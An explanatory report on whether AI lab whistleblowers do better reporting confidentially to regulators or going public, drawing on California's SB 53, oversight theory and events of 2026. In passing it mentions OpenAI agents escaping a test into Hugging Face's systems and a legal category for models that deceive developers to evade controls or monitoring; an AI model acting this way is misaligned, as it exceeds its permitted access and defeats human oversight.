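# Confidential reporting to regulators versus public disclosure by AI lab staff: which route leads governments to act

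## The routes open to lab staff, and what counts as state action

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger by someone inside an organisation. In the AI industry, whistleblowers are mostly researchers and engineers at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. They can report a concern confidentially to a public authority, or make it public by resigning with a statement, signing an open letter or talking to a journalist.

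Governments have few ways to learn of some dangers except from lab staff. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain that no broad US rule obliges an AI developer to publish dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. A company that sees something alarming in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone outside, unless existing law requires disclosure for another reason, such as a data breach or a loss to investors.

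Comparing the two routes by their effect on governments leaves out whether a warning was correct and whether the company changed course. Companies sometimes respond to a warning when no public authority does.

### Quiet channels, public disclosure and the mixed route

A quiet channel carries information to a public authority without making it public. For example, an engineer in California who believes that her employer has concealed a serious incident with a model can tell the state's Attorney General. SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, forbids the company to punish her for doing so.

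Public disclosure lets anyone read the concern. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, explained his resignation from Anthropic in a statement on X in early September 2026, according to AFP's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). Days later, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). That was a large response, but it came from companies rather than governments.

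On the mixed route, staff raise the same concern through a confidential channel and in public, in either order. In an early example from 2024, whistleblowers filed a complaint about OpenAI's employment agreements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, and the press soon reported it.

Many warnings fit none of these descriptions. According to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026), Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, sent its chief executive 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures to try to stop a deal with the Pentagon. Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals. An internal warning like Turner's often comes before a disclosure to the state, but on its own it gives officials nothing to act on. The same is true of a warning shared with an outside safety researcher,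 unless the researcher passes it on.

Two kinds of contract can keep staff from speaking out. A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing information that the company treats as confidential. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company, and it can apply even when the criticism reveals nothing confidential. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

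Retaliation is punishment for having made a report. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026) lists firing, demotion, cuts to pay or hours, harassment and reassignment to undesirable work. It is often hard for outsiders to tell whether a particular dismissal was retaliation. In the autumn of 2026, for example, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. They said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

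### A company's incident report and an employee's own report

California's SB 53 provides for two kinds of report to the state, which are easy to confuse. One comes from the company. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models above a computing threshold set in the law, must report every "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) or risk a civil penalty. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents, including a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The company has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

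The other comes from a person who has decided to speak. No statute compels the engineer in the example above to call the Attorney General. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, write that the labs have a legal responsibility and their employees a far greater moral one. The engineer needs legal protection, which a company filing a form does not. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, bars frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and from using contracts to block such reports. Covered employees are workers whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law gives no express protection to someone who takes the same facts to a newspaper.

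Both sorts of report can go to Cal OES. The Institute for Law & AI points out that because Cal OES is a government agency, an employee can also report a violation of law there under California's older labour law. An employee may also tell the state that the company never filed its report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts whom California's governor asked for advice before SB 53, discusses the two separately. It treats whistleblower protection as a means of transparency and gives adverse event reporting its own chapter.

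If officials act on a company's own filing, the case is not evidence that either whistleblowing route works. Companies also share information with governments outside any reporting law. Before Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026, it spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that examines advanced models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Companies also disclose incidents publicly. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had got out of a test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and outside researchers then found further incidents. Disclosures by staff, companies, victims and outside investigators therefore need to be counted separately.

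### The ladder of state action

Government action can range from a letter to a ban. The steps below are listed roughly from least to most binding on a company.

| Rung | What the authority does | What the company then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Letter of inquiry | Officials or legislators send written questions | Nothing, though silence may look bad |
| 2. Hearing | Legislators question witnesses, usually in public | Little, unless a subpoena comes with the invitation |
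| 3. Formal investigation | An agency opens a case on a possible breach of law | Keep its records and expect demands for them |
| 4. Subpoena | An authority orders testimony or documents | Comply, or contest the order in court |
| 5. Lawsuit or penalty | An authority sues or fines the company | Defend itself, settle or pay |
| 6. New law | A legislature sets a rule for the whole industry | Obey once the law takes effect |
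| 7. Order to stop training | An authority forbids further training of a model | Stop |

The order is rough because authorities skip rungs and combine them. On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned three former lab researchers and policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta while it weighed ten AI bills. Stan reported that Kokotajlo and Turner testified under subpoena and Coxon came voluntarily, so the council was on the second and fourth rungs at once, and the sixth was possible. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was also subpoenaed but did not attend, and the council's Speaker, Julie Menin, planned to go to court over it. Each rung describes the kind of power an authority has used, but the weight of that power also depends on who holds it, and a city council has less than a federal department.

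An authority's remit, the set of matters it may lawfully investigate, limits how far it can take a case. Merken and Scarcella note that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, could investigate a company for misrepresenting the safety of its systems. That would cover a company that hid a known danger from its customers, but it is much less clear what the commission could do about one that had described a dangerous training run honestly.

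No disclosure by lab staff, quiet or public, has yet led to a publicly known order to stop training. The closest government action is an order of 12 June 2026, in which the US government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. The order restricted access to finished models but did not restrict training. The Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

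As far as anyone has shown, the warning did not come from Anthropic's staff. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a source who told Reuters that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was among the technology leaders who raised security concerns about the models that week. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the whole chain of events to a phone call from Jassy. A private warning can apparently take a government from no action to a near-total shutdown of a product within days. A safety researcher without a chief executive's access to officials may not get such a fast response.

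Voluntary pauses by companies do not belong on the ladder of state action. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that in October 2026 twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to keep a pause on its most capable models until independent oversight existed. They could not order the company to do so, and their request was a letter of inquiry, the lowest rung.

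### Linking an action to a disclosure

A government may act after a disclosure without acting because of it. Judging a case therefore requires knowing what the authority did, how soon after the disclosure it acted, and whether officials gave the disclosure as their reason.

The House Democrats' letter does well on all of these. It put 11 sets of questions to OpenAI and is dated 29 October, about three weeks after the dismissals of the three researchers became news. In the first line, the lawmakers gave their reason as "concern over your decision to fire apparent whistleblowers". However, they were responding to the company's treatment of the three and its run of security incidents. The three had been in contact with an outside safety researcher, which is neither confidential reporting to the state nor public disclosure, and the lawmakers were still asking what the three had shared.

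The New York hearing is harder to classify. It took place about a month after Coxon's statement. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that he appeared at Menin's request and that Menin had urged AI whistleblowers to testify. His public resignation is almost certainly why he was asked to appear. It is less certain that it caused the hearing, since the council had a package of bills to consider and lawmakers elsewhere had been debating stronger controls since the Hugging Face incident in July.

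That overlap is typical of 2026, and it makes timing alone weak evidence. A short interval counts for more when the content also matches, for instance when officials demand documents that only the insider had mentioned. An official's own statement of the reason for acting is the best evidence, though it needs some caution. Politicians like to be seen standing up for a whistleblower and may cite one to support action they had already planned. A regulator with a confidential source has the opposite incentive, because naming the report could expose the person who made it. The test is therefore somewhat biased towards public disclosure, for reasons unrelated to which route works.

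### Quiet successes that nobody sees

This bias is part of a larger measurement problem. Everyone can see when a public warning fails, but a confidential report may succeed without leaving a trace, sometimes because the law keeps it confidential. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, for example, exempts covered employees' reports and companies' incident reports from the California Public Records Act, so journalists have no right to obtain them from the state.

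The government's response can be just as hard to see. The US government did not publish the June order to Anthropic, the reason for it or its legal basis (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). The Commerce Department also fairly regularly imposes export licence requirements on semiconductor companies through private letters that it does not publish. The public learned of the June order because Anthropic announced it, and of Jassy's part in it because people talked to reporters. If everyone had kept quiet, outsiders would not have known about the warning, even though it led to the shutdown of two leading models.

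Confidential reports that fail are more likely to become public than those that succeed, since a person whom a regulator ignores has a reason to go to the press. In a hypothetical case, staff make 20 confidential reports and regulators act on 10. One of the 10 successes becomes public, as do five of the failures, because the people who made those reports tell a journalist. An outsider who sees only these six cases would conclude that confidential reporting works about 17% of the time, when the true rate is 50%.

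Nobody can correct for this precisely, because the real numbers for AI are unknown. Totals published by agencies for the tips they receive and the cases they bring can partly correct for it, because they include reports that never made the news. For single cases, it makes sense to give a documented success from confidential reporting more weight than a documented failure, and to infer very little from a long silence.

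## What theory predicts about quiet and public warnings

Successful confidential reports often leave no public record, so counting known cases can't show which route works better. Theory can at least show where each route is likely to fail. Most of the relevant work predates today's AI companies and deals with government agencies, customers or courts, so applying it to AI labs takes some care.

### Four steps from a warning to state action

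Before a government acts on a warning, the warning has to reach an official and fall within that official's remit. The official has to be able to verify it, and someone with the power to act has to be willing to use it. The chance of state action is the product of these four steps:

P(action) = P(reach) × P(remit | reach) × P(verify | reach, remit) × P(willing | reach, remit, verify)

The vertical bar means "given", so each term is the chance that a warning passes one step if it has passed the steps before it. The terms are conditional because the steps affect each other. For example, an agency with a remit over AI training can often demand documents, so it will verify more warnings than an agency without that remit.

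Suppose a researcher believes her company is hiding the results of a dangerous training run. The table gives invented numbers for her options because nobody has measured the real ones.

| Route (invented numbers) | Reach | Remit | Verify | Willing | Chance of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet channel | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.049 |
| Public disclosure | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.114 |
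| Mixed route | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.228 |

A lab employee who reports confidentially will almost certainly reach an agency, but probably one with no power over training runs. If she has picked the right agency, she can hand over documents and name colleagues who will confirm her account, so the agency is fairly likely to verify it. However, nobody outside the agency knows about the report, and officials can shelve it with few consequences for themselves.

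Public disclosure reaches legislators, state attorneys general and several agencies at once, and at least one of them probably has authority to act. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Christopher Wylie's public account of how Cambridge Analytica harvested Facebook profiles set off a series of federal inquiries, although he risked liability for breaking non-disclosure agreements. That legal risk is one reason the verification number in the table is low, because the researcher may not dare to publish the documents that would prove her case. On the mixed route, officials have her documents and are also under public pressure, which doubles the chance of action compared with public disclosure alone.

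The ranking of the quiet and public routes depends heavily on the agency's remit. If a new law gave the agency clear power over training runs and the remit term rose from 0.3 to 0.9, the quiet route's chance would rise to 0.146, ahead of public disclosure. The two routes have equal chances when the remit term is about 0.70. The mixed route still leads, but only if going public does not hinder verification. If the company responded by locking away its records and the verification term fell to 0.3, the confidential report would add nothing.

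The example counts a letter of inquiry the same as an order to stop training. It leaves out delay, although a regulator who acts after two years is too late to affect a training run that ends in three months. It also leaves out retaliation, which affects how many people speak up. Suppose that 30 employees across the industry, each with a separate concern, would report it in confidence, but only ten would go public. With the table's numbers, the quiet route would then produce about 1.5 state actions and the public route about 1.1, even though each public warning is more than twice as likely to succeed.

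### Politicians respond to alarms that voters can hear

The best-known theory of when politicians are willing to act comes from the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), they tried to explain why the US Congress seemed to put so little effort into supervising federal agencies. They argued that Congress can choose between two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe as centralised, active, direct and costly, legislators read documents, commission scientific studies, make field observations and hold hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups watch the agencies and complain when something goes wrong.

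McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that legislators want credit from potential voters and supporters. Legislators who patrol for problems spend much of their time on ones that no supporter cares about. When they respond to an alarm, they know who will be grateful, and the person complaining has already done most of the searching. McCubbins and Schwartz therefore predicted that Congress would rely mainly on alarms, and argued that this was sensible oversight rather than neglect.

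Both routes open to lab staff are fire alarms in this sense, but they reach different people. A legislator can win credit for responding to a public warning, but very little for responding to one that voters never learn about. The theory therefore predicts that elected politicians will respond mostly to public disclosure. It predicts less about quiet reports, which usually go to career officials who do not stand for election.

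Alarms also work better for harms that have already happened. An overcharged customer knows it and can complain, but a catastrophe that has not happened yet has no victims. A politician who prevents one may get no credit, because voters will never see the harm they avoided. Lab staff are among the few people who can raise the alarm early, but they are a tiny share of voters. This is a reason to keep some patrols as well, such as the tests that AI safety institutes run on new models whether or not anyone has complained.

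### What resignation does to the evidence

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is about what people do when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Managers take complaints more seriously when the people making them could leave. But when leaving is too easy, the people who care most leave first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Loyalty delays exit, which gives voice more time to work.

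One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from trucks. The customers most likely to complain had already switched to trucks, and the railway could count on the state to cover its losses. A leading AI lab may be in a similar position. It has plenty of applicants and investors, so it can quickly replace a worried researcher who quits, leaving it with one fewer internal critic.

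A silent resignation therefore looks like the weakest choice for anyone who wants the government to act, because it removes a critic from the lab and gives officials no information. A public resignation combines exit with voice, which Hirschman thought made sense when an organisation's conduct affects everyone. Someone who stops buying a bad car is rid of the problem, but a researcher who leaves a lab still has to live with any disaster its models cause, so her choice is between objecting from inside and objecting from outside.

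What she hopes to get out of speaking matters too. Arce, in *Corporate Virtue*, models an employee who can monitor colleagues and report violations. She prefers reporting a violation to ignoring it if

H − m > −x

Here H is what a researcher gets for reporting a violation, which may be treatment as a hero or, if H is negative, retaliation. The cost of monitoring is m, and x is what she suffers if she does nothing about the violation. Arce considers two meanings for x, guilt by association and her share of the harm to the public. Resigning removes the guilt but not the harm, so a researcher who mainly wants to avoid guilt can leave, while one who fears the harm still has a reason to speak.

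In the basic version of Arce's game, employees break the rules with frequency (R + m) / (H + R + x), where R is the social penalty for snooping on a colleague who turns out to be innocent. With invented values of R = 2, m = 1 and x = 4, the frequency is one third if colleagues treat the whistleblower as a hero (H = 3) and 60% if they punish her (H = −1). Confidentiality can raise or lower H, because it protects her from retaliation but also means that nobody can applaud her. In a laboratory experiment, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, found that the prospect of public judgment could raise or lower the rate of whistleblowing.

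Giving up a salary and possibly equity also makes a warning more believable, since few people would do that over a concern they did not hold. This effect has a limit. *Whistleblowing and compliance in the judicial hierarchy* formally models someone who can make a sacrifice to alert a higher court that a lower court is not complying with it. In the model, whistleblowing is most informative when it is rare, and beyond a certain point it reduces compliance. If the same holds for AI labs, officials will learn much less from the tenth resignation over vague worries than from the first. Ten independent accounts of the same event would be more informative than ten vague warnings, because they corroborate each other.

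A sacrifice shows that someone is sincere, but officials still have to check whether she is right. Resignation makes that harder as time passes, because a former employee can describe only what she saw up to her last day. An employee who reports quietly and stays can answer follow-up questions about what the company is doing now, as long as the company does not find out that she reported.

### Why regulators should not act on every tip

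*An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy* (Heyes and Kapur, 2009) examines how readily a regulator should respond to tip-offs and how severely it should punish the wrongdoers it catches that way. It takes competing psychological theories of why employees become whistleblowers, turns each into a simple rule of behaviour, and looks for the best policy under each. The best policy depends on the employees' motive, but it generally doesn't involve imposing the harshest possible penalties or routinely pursuing complaints, even when pursuing them costs the regulator nothing.

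An employee's motive could determine how a regulator's response affects her decision to report. For example, an employee who wants to relieve her conscience may report whether or not anyone follows up. One who wants to prevent harm will report only if she expects the regulator to act. One with a grudge may report increasingly trivial matters if every complaint causes trouble for her employer. A regulator that pursues every report encourages both the employee who wants to prevent harm and the one with a grudge, and it usually cannot tell them apart.

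Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 whistleblowers chosen at random from lists of notable ones. They found apparently moral motives in at least 87% of cases, often mixed with others, and many of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on their report. Because the sample includes only well-known people who came forward, it cannot show how many others gave up. If AI researchers have similar motives, conscience alone might keep some of them using a quiet channel that never seems to produce action, while those who mainly want to prevent harm would go to the press.

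Retaliation against employees gives the regulator a different reason to hold back. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models a principal, an agent who may misbehave, and a monitor who knows whether the agent has. In the case of AI, the principal would be a regulator, the agent a company, and the monitor an employee. The regulator cannot verify the employee's message directly, and the company can credibly threaten to punish the employee if the regulator intervenes.

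If a regulator inspects only after a report, the company can infer from an inspection that somebody talked, even if the report stays sealed. The company can threaten to punish employees if an inspection occurs, so they keep quiet. A regulator that is too responsive to reports therefore ends up receiving none. To keep receiving them, it has to make its actions depend less predictably on what employees tell it.

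Suppose one lab in ten has an employee who files a report. If the agency inspects only those labs, every inspected lab knows it has an informant. If the agency instead inspects 80% of labs with a report and 20% of labs without one, the chance that an inspected lab has an informant is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. Punishing a suspected informant is then much riskier for the lab, because it may well not have one.

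The drawback is that the agency ignores one real report in five and spends much of its time at labs that nobody has complained about. Even an excellent regulator will therefore have a "willing" term below 1 in the four-step model, and its failure to act on one report may keep the channel open for later reports.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel's argument also implies that police patrols have a second use, because routine inspections provide cover for people who raise alarms. This suggests that quiet channels will work best at authorities that also inspect without a tip, and poorly at those that only wait for reports. Such cover is harder to provide at AI labs, because there are few of them and sometimes only a handful of people know about a given experiment. If an inspector asks about that experiment by name, the company can guess the source even if the agency inspects every other lab too.

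### When an official can overrule the company

In 2008, the political scientist Michael Ting published a formal model with assumptions much more favourable to quiet warnings. An employee's effort determines the quality of a project, and a manager decides whether to approve the project and discipline the employee. The employee can bypass the manager and reveal the project's quality to a politician, who can overrule the manager's decision. Both the employee and the politician want only good projects to go ahead.

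Ting's whistleblower has already passed most of the steps in the four-step model. The politician hears the report, learns the truth from it and has the power to intervene, so publicity would add nothing. If a government had an office with real authority over training runs and enough technical staff to judge a report, a researcher would have much less reason to go to the press.

Ting finds that protecting whistleblowers is not always good policy, because it can weaken a manager's ability to make employees work hard. Protection is clearly beneficial if the manager tends to reject projects. But if the manager tends to approve them, the lost effort may outweigh the value of the information whistleblowers provide, and the politician may do best to ban whistleblowing.

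This is a problem in AI, since managers at companies racing to release models presumably lean towards approval. But the result is only that the loss *may* be larger, depending on what is at stake. Somewhat lazier engineers are a real drawback when the worst outcome is a mediocre product, but a minor one when a bad project could cause many deaths. In that case, Ting's reasoning favours protection even for staff whose managers approve nearly everything.

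### Hardening the company or leaving the agency idle

The main objection to going public is that it makes the company defensive and politicises the issue. The company holds most of the evidence. Once it feels under attack, it may pass every answer through its lawyers, let fewer employees see test results and stop voluntarily sharing information with the government. These responses would make it less likely that the government can verify the warning.

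Politicisation mostly affects whether officials are willing to act. In *Motive Attributions Shape Judgments of Whistleblowers’ Moral Characters*, Brotzeller, van Houwelingen and colleagues (2025) describe public views of whistleblowers as polarised between hero and traitor, and argue that these views come from the motives people attribute to the whistleblower. In a qualitative study with 201 participants, those included prosocial, competitive and individualistic motives. A company can exploit this by suggesting that a former employee wants attention or works for a rival, without disputing the facts. Officials who sympathise with the company then have a reason to dismiss the warning, while the company's opponents may take it up for reasons largely unrelated to the danger.

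With the invented numbers from the table, this damage would have to be fairly large for the quiet route to be more likely to lead to action. By itself, either politicisation would have to cut officials' willingness from 0.5 to about 0.21, or hardening would have to cut verification from 0.3 to about 0.13. Smaller losses are enough if both happen. With verification at 0.2 and willingness at 0.3, the chance of action after public disclosure is 0.046, slightly below the quiet route's 0.049.

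The main objection to staying quiet is that an agency under no public pressure has little reason to take on a difficult case against a rich company when it could spend its budget on easier ones. Governments can still act without that pressure. The US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 apparently followed private warnings rather than a public campaign, though one of the people who gave them was Amazon's chief executive.

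Research on Congress supports this version. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein finds that congressional oversight significantly affects how agencies behave. One likely reason is that new legislation may follow a hearing. *A signaling theory of congressional oversight* models this threat formally. Hearings take effort, so a committee that holds them signals that it may also make the effort to draft and pass a bill overruling the agency. An agency that takes the signal seriously has a reason to compromise before the committee pursues a bill. If an agency has not acted on a warning about a dangerous model, a hearing could push it to act for the same reason.

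The pressure here comes from legislators, and publicity is only one way to get their attention. A researcher could brief a committee in confidence, and the committee could then question the agency without naming her. Fire-alarm theory suggests that legislators will be more willing to act if voters are paying attention, but public anger is not required.

Public pressure cannot give an agency legal power it lacks. It can only help find another authority that has the power or persuade a legislature to create it, and a new law may take much longer than a training run. If the agency could act but has chosen not to, publicity can help at once, so the objection to staying quiet is strongest in that case. Going public is most open to objection when the proof is still inside the company.

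The order of the two routes matters because a researcher who reports in confidence can still go public later, but she cannot take back a public statement. If she gives an authority her documents first, it has them before the company becomes defensive, and she can add public pressure if nothing happens. Whistleblowers often move roughly in this direction. In Beri and Baker's sample, half made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and over 80% made their last report to someone outside it. These outside recipients can include both regulators and journalists, so the figures only loosely support going to a regulator first.

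While an employee waits for the regulator to act on her confidential report, the danger may grow, and the regulator's first questions may be enough for the company to identify her. She can give officials several months if the danger is years away, but if it is only weeks away, she may have to send them the documents and speak publicly on the same day.

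## What the law lets each quiet channel receive and do

A confidential report is most likely to lead to action if it reaches an office with power over the danger. Statutes show which offices have that power, which employees can safely report to them, and who else may receive the report afterwards. In the United States, the offices that take reports from lab staff have little power over training runs, and the offices with more power have no known procedure for taking those reports. In the European Union, one office has both the power and a reporting procedure, but most researchers at the leading labs work outside the EU.

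### The incidents that companies must report in California

SB 53 is still the main US law on the subject. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (2026) reviewed California's AI safety laws in mid-November and concluded that SB 53 was so far the only one with real duties for frontier developers. Two newer California laws deal with AI auditors, but neither requires a lab to hire one.

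The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
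- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

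The deception category covers a warning sign, but the others require harm that has already happened, so an agent that breaks out of a test and into another company's servers without injuring anyone may not count. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hackings, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026).

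The usual 15-day reports go to Cal OES, but a 24-hour report of an imminent danger goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the emergency, such as the police, so Cal OES may not be the first office to hear about the worst cases.

Large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These are due every three months unless the company chooses another reasonable schedule. Many staff concerns arise during internal use, because a lab may use a model for months before releasing it.

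The companies write these summaries themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the basic design of SB 53 as trusting companies to manage their risks and disclose their evidence, then having public bodies verify their claims. An employee who has seen both the test results and the summary could greatly help those bodies do this.

### What Cal OES can do with a report

*Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES's web page on the law, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents in confidence. The law asks for the incident's date, a short description, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Cal OES must review companies' reports but only "may" review those from the public, so a lab employee who files as a member of the public has no guarantee that anyone will read her report.

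Even a report that Cal OES reads may lead to little action. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the office lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour. SB 53 doesn't authorise the office to demand a company's internal documents or impose fines.

However, both Cal OES and the Attorney General may send incident reports and covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, though neither has to. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. This could be Cal OES's most useful power, because a legislative committee can call a hearing and the US Commerce Department has already restricted two models.

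Forwarding also makes a report less private. Its exemption from California's public records law keeps journalists from obtaining it, but many officials in Sacramento and Washington may still see it.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from covered employees. These should give the first official figures on how often AI staff in California use this quiet channel. The law doesn't require either annual report to describe how the state responded, so they may not show whether coming forward made any difference.

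### When the Attorney General has a case

Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties under the main part of SB 53. The maximum is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no civil penalty under that clause if they don't.

SB 53 protects staff only at frontier developers, and it is not always clear which companies qualify, because the definition depends on how much computing power they used in training. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. More companies have probably crossed the threshold since then.

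The Attorney General also needs a violation to sue. Suppose a researcher believes that a training run is dangerous. If her company's published safety framework promised to pause at a certain level of capability and the company carried on, it has broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and the Attorney General could sue. The Attorney General could also sue if the company made a materially false or misleading statement about the risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

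But suppose the company described the risk accurately and never promised to pause. The law may still protect the researcher when she reports the danger. However, the institute says the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a legal violation, so her report might lead to no action even if she is right.

Staff therefore have a practical reason to check a danger against what the company has published. The Attorney General can act on a report that the company broke a promise, but may have nothing to enforce if the report only describes a dangerous model. Even a successful lawsuit would lead to a fine rather than an order to stop training.

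### Which staff can report, and to whom

California protects lab employees in two overlapping ways. Under the state's older labour law, any employee can report a suspected violation of law, including a breach of SB 53, to a government or law enforcement agency. SB 53 also protects covered employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report it to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate.

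SB 53's list of recipients does not include Cal OES. The older law protects a covered employee who tells Cal OES that her company failed to report an incident, but she may have no protection if she uses the same portal to warn of a catastrophic danger that involves no violation of law.

The law also doesn't protect reports to the press, even about imminent dangers. The Institute for Law & AI notes that "federal authority", which the law doesn't define, may not include members of Congress. A researcher who warns a sympathetic senator could therefore have less legal protection than one who writes to the Commerce Department, although the theory of fire-alarm oversight suggests that the senator has more reason to respond.

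The law doesn't make clear who counts as a covered employee. Its staff provisions define a critical safety incident slightly more broadly than its company reporting rules do, and include theft of model weights that leads only to loss of property. On a broad reading, this covers anyone in information security, because their job includes protecting the weights. A narrow reading might cover only people on a safety team who work on catastrophic risk. The institute thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide.

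Contractors generally have no protection under either law, although labs use them for work such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its advice to employers, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, suggests that developers make sure their contractors adopt compliant practices too, because California defines "employee" broadly and can hold two companies jointly responsible for the same worker.

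If a company retaliates, SB 53 makes it easier for the employee to win her case. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the tougher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge can also grant temporary relief while the case continues and make the company pay her legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation, up to $10,000 per violation, is a much weaker deterrent.

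Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and at least quarterly they must share reports and responses with all directors and officers except those the report accuses. The institute warns that companies could probably work out who wrote an anonymous report, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying.

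Going to the state doesn't guarantee anonymity either, because the law doesn't require the Attorney General or Cal OES to keep a reporting employee's identity confidential. LawAI's comments before the bill passed, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), proposed a dedicated government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers, partly so that companies could trust it with their secrets. SB 53 instead lets covered employees use the Attorney General's general whistleblower hotline, whose staff refer calls to other authorities.

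SB 53 is poorly suited to concerns about government use of AI. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A warning like Alex Turner's about Google's Pentagon deal would probably fall outside the law's protection for reporting catastrophic dangers, even if it came from a covered employee in California.

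### The dispute over the late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The San Francisco Public Press traced the narrower wording to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. Earlier that year, the governor's expert advisers had recommended covering contractors and third parties.

The narrowing disappointed some early supporters. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, said it threatened accountability in a barely regulated industry. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy argued that an employee would need a "crystal ball" to show that a problem would cause enough damage to qualify.

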